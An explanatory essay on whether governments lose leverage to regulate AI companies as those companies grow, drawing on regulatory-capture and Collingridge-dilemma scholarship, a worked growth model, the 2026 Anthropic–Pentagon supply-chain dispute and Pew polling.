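# Whether governments lose the power to regulate AI companies as those companies grow

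## What regulatory leverage is and where company power comes from

Regulatory leverage is a government's ability and willingness to make a company do what it would not otherwise do. Whether governments will keep that leverage over artificial intelligence (AI) companies depends largely on timing. The few firms that train the most capable AI systems, along with their suppliers, may come to support a great deal of employment, tax revenue, investment and household savings several years before anybody can show that their products are gravely dangerous. A government that then wants to restrain them might find that it lacks the means, or that it is no longer willing to accept the economic damage. Economists and political scientists have argued over similar problems since the 1960s, and many of the ideas people now apply to AI companies come from work on older industries such as railways, oil and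 banking.

### Ability and willingness

The ability to regulate starts with legal authority, meaning a statute that lets an agency demand a document, stop a sale or impose a fine. The agency also needs staff with the expertise to tell whether the company's answers are true, inspectors and lawyers to enforce the law, and penalties too large for a company to treat as a running cost. Willingness is what officials will sacrifice to use these powers, such as a factory, a year of growth, a donor's goodwill or an election. A lack of ability is easy to confuse with a lack of willingness, because in both cases the company carries on as before.

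In the British bank rescue of October 2008, the government wanted every large bank to take state capital but lacked the means to compel them all. Ministers wanted healthy banks included because a scheme that only weak banks join leaves the taxpayer owning only weak banks. *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, by Culpepper and Reinke, reconstructs the negotiations from interviews with senior policymakers. HSBC, which had earned about a fifth of its profits in Britain in the preceding years, refused and told the government that it would go to court. "We couldn't force HSBC", one adviser recalled. That same month in Washington, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson made a similar demand of Wells Fargo, an equally healthy bank that did nearly all its business in the United States. When its chief executive objected, Paulson pointed to the regulators in the room and warned him to expect a call the next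 day declaring his bank short of capital, and Wells Fargo took the money.

Culpepper and Reinke point out that the United States has courts too. They attribute the difference to how much each bank stood to lose by antagonizing its regulator. A government's ability to press a company therefore depends partly on where the company makes its money, and a well-drafted statute alone does not guarantee that ability.

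A government can have ample means to regulate but no will to use them. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which once decided which airlines could fly between American states, had full power to admit new carriers. But the economist George Stigler observed in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that the board had not let any new major airline start up since it was created in 1938.

Some of the doubt about AI regulation is about governments' ability to regulate. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Gary Marchant, who wrote that existing agencies lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate any emerging technology comprehensively, "even if they wanted to". By contrast, the argument that governments lose power over AI companies as those companies grow is mostly about governments' willingness to regulate.

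### Why the order of events matters

People who study AI call the transition from systems of roughly human ability to systems far beyond it "takeoff." In a gradual takeoff, AI capabilities and their economic effects grow steadily over several years. A sudden takeoff takes months or less.

If takeoff is sudden, a company would train a system with alarming abilities while its products still accounted for little of national output. A government could move against the company without putting many jobs, pensions or tax receipts at risk, but it would lack time, and perhaps the expertise to recognize what had happened.

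If takeoff is gradual, economic weight comes first, meaning the revenue, investment, employment, tax and household wealth that depend on a firm or industry. Businesses rebuild their work around AI tools, pension funds hold the shares, and towns budget for the property tax from a data centre. Harms occur along the way, but many are small or disputed, and officials weigh each one against benefits that voters already enjoy. By the time evidence of serious danger convinces most people, regulators may well have become more capable, since they have had years to hire and learn, but using that capability would put more jobs, savings and tax revenue at risk than it would have earlier.

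Many people who worry about AI regard a gradual takeoff as the safer path because it gives engineers warnings and legislators time. The political argument is that, despite these advantages, a gradual takeoff also gives the industry time to acquire dependants, which makes it harder to regulate. The size of this drawback depends on how fast officials learn compared with how fast the industry acquires dependants. A sudden jump in capability could have the same drawback. Investors pay today for capabilities they expect in five years, so the industry can become very large before the jump happens.

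### Where company power comes from

Economic weight becomes political influence only when people with a shared interest act on it. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, explains why many of them never do. If a law benefits everyone in a group whether or not they helped to pass it, each member does best by leaving the work to the others. Suppose the law is worth *V* to the whole group, one member's share of the gain is *s*, and the campaign for it costs *C*. That member will pay for the campaign alone if *sV* is greater than *C*. A firm that expects 30 per cent of a $100 million gain will spend $5 million on the campaign even if its rivals contribute nothing. If ten million consumers bear the $100 million equally, each loses $10, which is too little to justify giving up a working day to oppose the law. Olson concluded that unless a group is small or something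 compels its members, they "will not act to achieve their common or group interests" (quoted by Ostrom).

American sugar policy is an example. The federal government keeps the domestic price high, in part by restricting how much foreign sugar can enter at a low tariff. In 2023 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, estimated that growers gain $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion a year. The policy costs consumers $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year, or about $7 to $10 per person, according to BakeryandSnacks' article on the same findings, *GAO report finds current US sugar policy needs reform* (2023). The gains are much more concentrated. GAO's *Sugar Program* (1993) estimated that 1 per cent of sugar farms received 42 per cent of the growers' benefits in 1991.

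Olson's rule is less reliable than its fame suggests. The sociologist Pamela Oliver noted that larger groups also have more resources and more people who might contribute them, which would explain why field evidence often did not fit the theory. A few thousand committed members are sometimes enough to represent a large public.

Stigler argued that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. A regulator serving the industry it oversees instead of the public is now called regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article.

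One of Stigler's cases was weight limits on trucks. Around 1930, trucks were beginning to take freight from the railways, and every state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana capped loads at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, and at 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Comparing the 48 states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where long rail hauls made trucks less of a threat to the railways, and where the roads were good enough to bear the load. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The railways and the farmers each got part of what they wanted, and the condition of the roads also mattered.

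In Stigler's theory, a bigger industry brings a party more votes and money, but it also asks for costlier favours, which arouse more opposition from other industries. For example, veterinarians' customers were livestock farmers with a clear interest in cheap treatment, and veterinarians obtained licensing laws later in the states with the most livestock relative to their rural population. Stigler admitted that his statistics on licensing were weak overall. He also thought it useless to urge a captured agency to reform, since only a change in its political support would change its conduct. Such a change came soon afterwards in airlines and trucking, which Congress had opened to new competitors by 1980 against the wishes of most established carriers.

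The Yale political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business holds a "privileged position" that does not depend on lobbying, votes or political spending. Blokland explains Lindblom's reasoning in *Politics is no Match for Business*. In a market economy, private firms make most investment decisions, and so largely determine jobs, prices and growth. A government can lose office because of any of these, but it cannot order firms to invest; it can only make investment attractive. An official who understands this will defer to business and, in Lindblom's words, "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured" into it. Many political scientists of the time treated companies, unions and churches as rival groups of the same kind, and The New York Review of Books praised *Politics and Markets* for making clear that these groups are not equal.

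Blokland's example is the car factory that Tesla opened in 2022 in Brandenburg, a thinly populated German state with an annual output of about €74 billion. Tesla had invested roughly €5 billion and promised 12,000 initial jobs. The state government, under a Social Democratic premier, took on the rezoning, the roads and the water supply, and moved a railway station. Its economics minister told an interviewer that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had promised to respect German labour law, which already binds every employer in Germany. The ministers had become very accommodating, but environmental reviews and residents' appeals still went ahead, so Tesla had no final building permit at the start of 2022, half a year after production should have begun.

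Political scientists call the influence that Lindblom described structural power. It comes from governments' dependence on a firm's investment, whether or not the firm asks for anything. Instrumental power is influence gained by deliberate action, such as lobbying, donations and hiring former officials. Culpepper and Reinke compare structural power to the cards in a poker player's hand, and instrumental power to everything else that helps her win, from her composure to the jobs she might later offer the other players. They add that a firm can also use its structural power deliberately, as HSBC did. American banks had closer contact with their Treasury than British banks had with theirs, but got a worse deal. Woll (2016), in *Politics in the Interest of Capital*, likewise concluded that lobbying resources do not explain why bank rescues differed between countries.

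The distinction matters for remedies because stricter campaign-finance law would reduce a company's instrumental power but leave a government just as worried about losing the next investment. Structural power also has limits. In *Structural Power in Latin America* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Tasha Fairfield reported that business in the region blocked some tax increases but failed to block others, and that explaining the pattern required looking at both kinds of power together.

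### Who the AI industry is

The AI industry includes at least four kinds of business. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose models. Chip makers supply the processors. Nvidia, the largest seller, designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent computing power to developers and other customers. Data-centre builders, a mix of property firms, contractors and specialist operators, construct the buildings and secure the land, water and electricity. Some companies fit more than one category, and Google, which also designs its own chips, is involved in all four.

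AI developers, chip makers, cloud companies and data center builders all gain when people use more AI, but they disagree on most specific rules. A law that requires safety tests before a model's release falls on developers, and a chip maker will mind only if it cuts orders. Export limits reduce chip makers' sales, but a developer may welcome them because they slow its foreign rivals. Nvidia has campaigned against American restrictions on sales to China, while Anthropic has publicly supported them. A cloud company would like many developers competing for its machines, so it has reason to dislike licensing rules that only two or three could meet. But it may also own a stake in one of those few, as Microsoft does in OpenAI and Amazon does in Anthropic. Builders want permits, tax breaks and cheap power, and have little direct interest in what the models running in their data centers are allowed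 to do.

Political assets are also unevenly distributed across the industry. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, names four things that make an interest group strong: the number of votes it can deliver, a message the public sympathises with, money, and a spread of supporters that suits the electoral map. Developers and chip makers have money but few employees for their size. Builders can offer construction jobs and local tax revenue in many electoral districts. These parts of the industry might have all four strengths if they acted together, but if divided they could lobby against one another, as the railways did against the truckers.

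### Three positions and what divides them

One position is that governments lose leverage as the industry grows, so Callander describes regulation as a race between policymakers who are still learning and an interest group that is already gaining strength. A second is that growth brings more regulation, because a larger industry harms and alarms more people, provokes organised opposition, and raises the issue's salience, meaning how much voters notice it and let it affect their vote. A third is that governments should wait before writing special rules for AI, because the general law on fraud, contracts and injury already applies to it and, as Dickinson argues, early statutes tend to protect the large firms that help shape them.

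People who expect governments to lose leverage over AI companies must show that lobbying and election money change what legislators do about AI. They must also show that fear of losing investment, growth or a town's tax base holds officials back, and that banks and technology platforms are fair precedents. Older evidence casts doubt on the first claim. American Affairs describes Mark Smith's study of well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the country's biggest spenders on lobbying, had taken a side. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was with it. People who expect growth to bring regulation must explain the recent record of AI rules and show that public attention will last long enough to produce laws that are enforced. Advocates of waiting must show that a government that holds off can still act later.

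People on the same side of these disputes might still disagree on two practical questions. One is whether a few large firms are easier to regulate than many small ones. The other is whether legislators can give regulators real authority before developers become indispensable, without locking in the wrong rules.

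## The argument that leverage shrinks as AI firms grow

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) gives the best-known account of why it is hard to decide when to regulate a new technology. While a technology is young, a government can change its course easily, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "change has become expensive, difficult, and time-consuming" (quoted in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies*). This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. People who expect governments to lose leverage over AI companies mostly start from it, then add an explanation of who will resist the change and how.

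### How a technology becomes hard to change

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why a technology's effects are hard to know early on. The technology is still changing, and its effects appear only after people have built it, sold it widely and rearranged their lives around it. An engineer who studied a car in 1900 could have measured its exhaust but would have learned nothing about the commuter suburbs that cars later made possible.

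A mature technology is hard to control because of what Collingridge called entrenchment. Other technologies, firms and habits adjust to it, until nobody can change it without changing them as well. This happens without a plan, through decisions that are each sensible on their own. A supplier designs a part to fit, a town widens a road, or a worker trains on one machine and never learns its rival. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), a blog post, adds that users quickly absorb new tools into daily life and then expect better ones. The benefits of an innovation also tend to arrive immediately, and the harms later.

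Collingridge's case was lead in petrol, on which he also supervised a thesis at Aston (McEvoy, 1979). In 1921 Thomas Midgley found that traces of a lead compound stopped engine "knocking", which happened when fuel ignited too early. Physicians had known since antiquity that lead was poisonous, as Sutton notes in a history of the fuel, but Midgley and his backers insisted that leaded petrol was safe. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (Kovarik, 1994) argues that other viable additives existed. In 1924 workers died violently insane after refinery accidents. At one plant, according to the BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?*, hallucinations of insects were so common that people called the laboratory "the house of butterflies".

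Yandell Henderson, a professor of physiology at Yale, told a conference that lead was as serious a threat to public health as infectious disease. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* quotes his prediction that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that the poisoning would be insidious. The United States still chose leaded petrol as its main fuel in 1925.

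At that point the country could easily have chosen differently. Carmakers then built engines with higher compression, which knock on ordinary petrol, and refiners came to rely on a cheap additive instead of more expensive refining. Leaded petrol also created demand for a second additive. Chemistry World's *The rise and fall of leaded petrol* explains that burnt lead forms a solid oxide that soon jams an engine, so Midgley added ethylene dibromide to turn the lead into a vapour. By the 1970s a government that wanted lead out of petrol had to deal with engines, refineries and the fuel trade all at once.

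This history clearly shows that regulating late is difficult, but it is much less clear that regulators were ignorant early on. Scientists urged the American government to investigate as soon as General Motors proposed the additive. They lacked proof that the thin traces in exhaust would harm the public, and as the industry grew, it gained influence over that proof. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, found that as leaded petrol became more profitable, the industry financed sympathetic scientists, who came to control the criteria for judging lead's effects on health. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe the "Kehoe" problem, in which a few experts dominate a field. It is named after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings set an erroneous threshold for safe exposure. A profitable industry can therefore delay recognition of the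 harm, as well as make it harder to act afterwards.

Political pressure can have a similar effect without any hired experts. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters about natural resources such as fisheries. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can take each year without exhausting the stock. Officials who set the limit hear daily from people who want a higher one, so they tend to settle on the optimistic end of the estimates, and the fleet overfishes despite laws meant to prevent it. The same could happen with AI while experts still dispute the evidence of danger, a dispute that may last several years.

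Governments did eventually remove lead from petrol, though leaded petrol lasted for about a century. Removing it was easier because lead disables catalytic converters. Carmakers had to fit converters to control other pollutants, so they needed unleaded fuel, and a powerful industry no longer had a reason to defend the additive.

### Collingridge's remedy and its critics

Collingridge thought that people will always misjudge new technologies, but he did not conclude that control is hopeless. He thought a society should prefer technologies where it can discover mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars constantly cite the dilemma but seldom engage with this part of his work.

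He called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision the "control cost". He advised that where nobody knows this cost in advance, a society should choose options with low fixed costs, so that it loses little by abandoning them. It should also keep several technologies going at once, to avoid relying on any one, and prefer many small units to a few large ones. He listed long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure as the signs of an inflexible technology, and applied them to prefabricated tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Large scale might bring savings while everything goes well, but it makes mistakes slow and expensive to fix.

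By these signs, AI is a mixed case. A company can withdraw a model in an afternoon or retrain it within months, but the data centres and power connections behind it take years and billions of dollars to build. A hospital that has reorganised its records around the model cannot quickly switch back either.

Collingridge warned about planners who build just in case. An energy ministry forecasts high demand and builds power stations because it fears a shortage more than a surplus. Consumers then get used to abundant power and use more of it, so the forecast looks correct, and the ministry builds again. He called this the hedging circle. He also thought that competition, whether among firms or countries, makes a technology harder to redirect, since the rivals all improve the same design and stop looking at others.

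Collingridge's political advice drew on Charles Lindblom, who studied how governments make decisions and described the privileged position of business. Lindblom's earlier work had recommended making policy in small steps, with the affected groups objecting and adjusting along the way. Collingridge went further, arguing that societies should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. He wanted rival groups to share power over such decisions, each with a veto. His reasoning is an argument against giving lavish subsidies and tax allowances to a favoured technology.

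Genus and Stirling think the weakest part of Collingridge's remedy is its politics. Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as an affected party, or how those people would get their way against much more powerful ones. They also doubt that small steps suit a problem like climate change, which calls for large changes quickly. The political gap matters for AI companies because somebody has to insist on the reversible option, and that person needs leverage when the choice is made. Collingridge's remedy is a good reason to act early, but it doesn't give anyone that leverage.

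*Social Control of Technological Risks* objects instead that history refutes the bleakest form of the dilemma. Advocates of pollution control often lost at first but won later. Manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before they had to make them clean, but control caught up because the growing number of cars made it easier to argue that the damage was serious. The article counts this record as a success only if there is no sudden environmental collapse in the meantime. It also says control has worked best where scientists already understood how the harm came about, and worst for technologies with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" capabilities. General-purpose AI seems to fit that description better than car exhaust does.

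### Callander's race

Callander concentrates on how people who profit from a technology turn their interest into political force, which Collingridge discusses less. Callander's argument starts from the assumption that people learn most of what matters about a technology, especially its effects on society, by using it. Gans has shown that, on this assumption, a government might even do well to speed up adoption so that the lessons come sooner. If researchers could instead discover all of AI's harms in a laboratory, a government could hold the industry back until they had finished, a case that Acemoglu and Lensman have analysed.

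Use also makes the industry larger. Size doesn't automatically bring political strength, so Callander explains why a larger industry should be politically stronger. Elected officials need votes, so they have reason to act for groups that can deliver them, but not for voters who have never heard of an issue or would vote the same way regardless. Following Olson, Callander would therefore predict a law by weighing the organised groups on each side and paying less attention to opinion polls.

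Each of the four strengths he lists can increase with use:

- Numbers include everybody in the value chain, so they rise when a logistics firm or a law practice builds its work on AI, even if the developer hires nobody.
- The message improves if the public likes the products and sympathises with the companies that sell them.
- Money comes from sales and, often sooner, from investors.
- Coverage improves as customers and suppliers spread across enough electoral districts to matter under the voting system in place.

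Callander's alarming example is the cryptocurrency industry, which used the enormous market valuations of its largest companies to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

The government therefore loses control as learning proceeds. Gans analysed two cases, one in which society can reverse its adoption of AI and one in which it cannot. Callander instead treats adoption as becoming harder to reverse as the industry grows. A government that promises to try AI and withdraw it if something goes wrong may be able to keep that promise in the first two years but not in the sixth, when something does go wrong.

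The companies may also know more about the harms than the government does. Callander and Li found that a policymaker has trouble getting this information from firms that hope to profit from AI, and that market competition makes this harder. So as the companies grow, the public gains more experience of AI, but the best-informed people have more reason to withhold what they know.

Callander also expects politics to lock the industry into a technical approach too early. The firms that reach the market first are also the first to hire lobbyists and get to know legislators. When a newcomer threatens to overtake them with a different design, they can lobby for standards that favor their own designs. Newcomers anticipate this, so they find it safer to copy the leaders and compete on price or quality than to try something unfamiliar.

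Suppose that the leading developers all train very large models in very large data centres, and that a safety standard consists of tests written for such models. A new company has a design that is easier for outsiders to inspect, but the tests do not fit it, and the company cannot get certified without paying for new ones. Investors put their money into another large model instead. The standard might protect the public reasonably well in other respects, but nobody finds out whether the inspectable design would have worked.

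Economists already knew other ways an early technology can lock out better ones. For example, engineers get better at making a design as they make more of it, so the public at least gets a cheaper product. Callander sees no such benefit when political influence causes the lock-in, and calls it a pure inefficiency. This lock-in would also reduce a government's leverage later, since officials can't move companies to a safer design unless one exists. Collingridge advised keeping several options open for the same reason.

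Callander assumes, rather than measures, how fast policymakers learn and how fast AI companies gain influence. His main remedies are to give a regulator authority early and to adopt a structure that keeps the industry's money apart from its jobs and public appeal. Both would work by making influence grow more slowly as companies get bigger. Even if every step of his argument holds, learning and influence may not grow at comparable speeds. A few million early users could reveal a good deal about fraud, bad medical advice or unfair hiring long before AI companies can swing an election. But wide use of present systems may teach little about dangers that appear only in much more capable ones.

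### The gradual-takeoff version

People who worry about more capable AI systems reached a similar conclusion through different reasoning. Many had assumed that a slow takeoff would help. The Global Priorities Project, in a post shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that people would see the issue as imminent, and that public support for work on it could match or exceed support for work on climate change. The amount of work might then grow to hundreds of times everything done before.

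Addison's short forum post *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?* (2021) takes a gloomier view. Addison had long expected a sudden takeoff in which one developer pulls far ahead, but had become half persuaded that takeoff would be slow and "multipolar", with several developers of similar strength. In the sudden case, he thought the priorities were fairly clear: make the leading laboratories care about safety, and solve the technical problem rigorously, because there would be only one attempt. He expected a slow takeoff to make the technical problem easier but the laboratories harder to persuade about safety, because they would be "increasingly economically incentivized to ignore it". He also thought increasingly powerful private interests might capture governments, and had a vaguer fear that propaganda made with AI would damage governments' ability to function.

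The argument is that in a gradual takeoff, AI companies gain customers, investors and prestige before there is convincing evidence of danger. Politicians begin to present the companies as proof of national strength, so restraining them would be embarrassing. Each year's systems are only somewhat more capable than the previous year's, so no particular year seems like the right time to stop.

Mauricio, a commenter on Addison's post, asked why size should make a company less careful. He argued that, at worst, companies in a slow takeoff would feel as little economic or regulatory pressure to be safe as he would expect in a sufficiently fast one, so a slow takeoff would not make safety harder. He could imagine companies hiding accidents from their own staff, or preferring to hire people who do not worry about safety. But he thought companies also want talented employees, some of whom do worry,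 and want them to understand the systems they work on. Trying to hide risks might also draw more attention to them. He expected a slow takeoff to bring more small and medium accidents, with enough time for a frightened public to change the rules or its buying habits.

Addison guessed in reply that safe systems cost 10 per cent more to build. He thought a few laboratories "not yet ruthlessly optimized" could probably be persuaded to pay the extra, but a trillion-dollar company would need a great deal of public pressure, because its bosses had risen by watching costs of that size closely.

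But 10 per cent is the same share for a small company as for a large one, and Mauricio pointed out that this answer was missing a step. He suggested two possibilities. Shareholders with more at stake might appoint executives who pursue profit more single-mindedly, or fiercer competition might ruin the companies that do not. He then listed reasons to expect the opposite. Richer shareholders might care less about each extra dollar, clearer evidence of danger might make them spend more on safety, and a company with a long lead would have less to fear from its rivals. Addison replied that "this all seems reasonable".

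By the end of the exchange, the claim about companies' own motives was weakly supported, but the claim about governments does not depend on it. A company could care about safety as much in its tenth year as in its first and still be much harder to overrule in the tenth if ministers thought its judgement was wrong. The argument depends only on companies becoming harder for officials to overrule as they grow.

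Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who replied to the same post, was more concerned with time and cost. He used the term "alignment tax" for the extra time, money and computing power a company needs to make a system do a job safely. He thought that perhaps every company would pay a tax of 1 per cent, but far fewer would if safety took a hundred times the computing power and three more years of testing. He also asked how slow a slow takeoff would be. A century might be enough, but ten years might be enough only if somebody quickly found a cheap and obvious solution. Even after researchers agree on good practice, he wrote, it could take years or decades for everyone who matters to adopt it, because standards committees, regulators and treaties move slowly.

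### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. Suppose the AI industry's political weight starts at 1 and doubles every year, and the government can overcome resistance up to a weight of 8. That limit depends on its legal powers, its staff and how much economic pain its leaders will accept. The industry reaches 8 in year 3, after which the government can no longer impose a rule. If the knowledge needed to write the right rule arrives in year 4, it is a year too late.

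If the industry doubles every 18 months instead, three doublings take four and a half years, and the government has half a year to spare. If the industry doubles every year but the government's capacity doubles every two years, the window closes in year 6.

| Industry's weight doubles every | Government's capacity | Window closes | Knowledge that arrives in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | stays at 8 | year 3 | comes 1 year too late |
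| 12 months | stays at 16 | year 4 | comes just as the window closes |
| 18 months | stays at 8 | year 4.5 | leaves half a year |
| 12 months | starts at 8, doubles every 2 years | year 6 | leaves 2 years |

If the industry doubles every *d* years, and the government's capacity starts at *C* times the industry's size and doubles every *g* years, the window closes after log₂*C* ÷ (1/*d* − 1/*g*) years. With *C* = 8, *d* = 1 and *g* = 2, it closes after 3 ÷ ½ = 6 years.

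A government that starts out twice as strong extends the window for regulation by only one doubling period, here one year. Steady growth in capacity helps more, and if capacity doubles as fast as the industry does, the window never closes. Legislators also need time to act once they know what to do. With 18-month doubling, they had half a year left at that point, so a law that takes a year to pass would come half a year too late.

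The example assumes the necessary knowledge arrives in year 4, which does not fit Callander's view that people learn from use. Suppose instead that it arrives when the industry reaches a weight of 16. If the industry doubles every year, that is still year 4, one year after the window closes. If it doubles every 18 months, that is year 6, a year and a half after the window closes. Slower growth lengthens the delay because it also slows learning. Slowing the industry helps only if knowledge or regulatory capacity grows independently of it, for example through laboratory testing or an agency that keeps hiring and training. If capacity doubled every two years and the industry every 18 months, the window would stay open until year 18.

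People who believe that growth brings more regulation dispute the figure of 8 for the government's capacity. They think capacity depends on public alarm, which rises as the industry reaches and harms more people. Capacity could then keep pace with the industry for years, as it eventually did with car exhaust, or jump from 8 to 30 in the week after a serious accident. A pessimist can accept the jump and still question how long it would last, since a law must be enforced for years after the vote.

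Those who would wait before writing special rules for AI dispute the deadline, because general law already applies to AI and a government that has passed no AI statute by year 3 has not given up its power. They would also reject the assumption that a rule written inside the window is better than none, because the people writing it in year 2 would not know what people will have learned by year 4. Callander's lock-in argument partly supports them, since the first companies would try to shape early standards. But they disagree with him about what the industry will be able to block later. If he is right, a large industry can also resist general law, by settling cases quietly or persuading legislators to limit its liability.

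The example also gives the whole industry a single weight, which assumes that its members always act together. If chip makers and developers want opposite things from the same bill, some of the industry's weight should be added to the government's side.

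## The case that growth brings more regulation

Public alarm can raise a government's capacity to regulate as an industry grows, but only if the people the industry harms complain and voters notice the industry. Without public alarm, a government can still refuse a contract or a permit to even a very large company.

### Business wins when few people are watching

The best-known argument about voters' attention comes from Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), which examines who shapes the rules on corporate control in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. The blog post *Quiet politics* (2011) explains that Culpepper focused especially on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Managers care intensely about these rules because a takeover can cost them their jobs. Few voters have any opinion on them, so political parties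 gain little by taking a stand, and legislators tend to defer to the managers. Culpepper attributed managers' success in shaping the rules to this deference and to their superior lobbying capacity, rather than to campaign donations.

Culpepper contrasted takeovers with executive pay in a chapter called *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay*. The same managers have a great deal at stake in both, but anybody can understand a chief executive's salary and get angry about it, so a politician can win votes by attacking it. His closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, sums up the book's argument as "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Mark Smith's finding that the US Chamber of Commerce tended to lose without public opinion behind it is consistent with this.

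Culpepper's theory is about issues, so applying it to AI requires the further premise that a larger industry draws more attention to the rules that govern it. By late 2026 AI had reached ordinary politics. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia senator who won his race that November, attacked "tech titans" for building bunkers while they warned of human extinction. Culpepper's theory also limits where Callander's advice to count organised groups and pay less attention to polls applies. That advice should work well on issues that get little public attention, but on prominent ones a legislator also has to worry about voters who belong to no group.

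### Harms that come before the gravest danger

Many of AI's early harms are easier to notice than those of leaded petrol, which stayed in use so long partly because people could not see what was harming them. An NDTV Profit report on the 2026 midterm elections linked that year's growing public concern to a backlash against data centres and a series of AI-enabled hacks. Mauricio expected roughly this from a slow takeoff.

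These harms also fall heavily on particular people, which by Olson's argument gives each of them more reason to organise. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was driverless trucks running day and night, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Households that blame a data centre for their electricity bills, and factories that buy power from the same grid, have a similar reason to organise. A disaster caused by some future system threatens everybody, but it gives no particular trade or town more reason to campaign than any other.

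In the hopeful version of the argument, people with immediate grievances get governments to create a regulator, which already has staff and legal powers when a graver danger appears. Regulation of car exhaust caught up in a similar way. Evidence of harm can also change minds inside the industry, and by October 2026 some leaders of frontier developers were asking for a slower pace so that regulation could catch up.

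The argument depends on the order in which harms arrive. If the first serious accident is also the worst, only earlier complaints could have prompted regulation in time to prevent it. The regulator also needs powers that suit the later danger. An agency set up to handle complaints about electricity prices would have no reason to employ anyone who can examine an AI model.

### Contracts, permits and prosecutors

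A law that lets a government cancel a contract applies equally to a company with fifty employees and one with fifty thousand. A growing company may need more from the state, because larger data centres need larger grid connections and more building permits, and a chip maker with more foreign customers needs more export licences. Prosecutors also have more conduct to examine when a company has more customers and staff.

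In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested the government's power over contracts. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

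Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws its timeline from the court's opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that language, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day Hegseth and President Trump announced on social media that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain.

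On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk" and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of all Anthropic products within 180 days. The order also barred contractors from using them in their work for the department, so it reached well beyond the $200 million contract.

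The department had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the designation under one of the statutes, which covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The judge found that a supplier enforcing its contract terms in good faith did not fit that description. The judge also found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

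On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training restrictions into it. The judges saw "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but held that the act's definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The department could therefore keep removing Claude, though the ruling did not bar Anthropic from other federal agencies. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

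The case is good evidence that a leading developer's size does not protect it from a determined government. Less than two weeks passed between Hegseth's demand and the removal order. But although the department could punish Anthropic, it could not make the company drop its restrictions. Anthropic gave up the business instead. A company with many other customers can make that choice, much as HSBC did in 2008.

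Removing Claude within 180 days would also hurt the department unless it could manage without it. A government that relied on one developer for most of its work would hurt itself by carrying out the same threat.

Hegseth was also trying to remove Anthropic's limits on the use of its model. A later government could use its contracts to demand stricter safety testing, and this might be easier because the 2018 act applies whatever the government's motive. But the administration that moved quickly against Anthropic has also resisted slowing AI down, for fear that China would gain an advantage. The government kept its power as the company grew, but that is little evidence that officials will want to use it for safety.

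### What Americans think of AI

The nonpartisan Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The 2021 survey used slightly different wording. The latest survey, published in *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), covered 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

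| Date of survey | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
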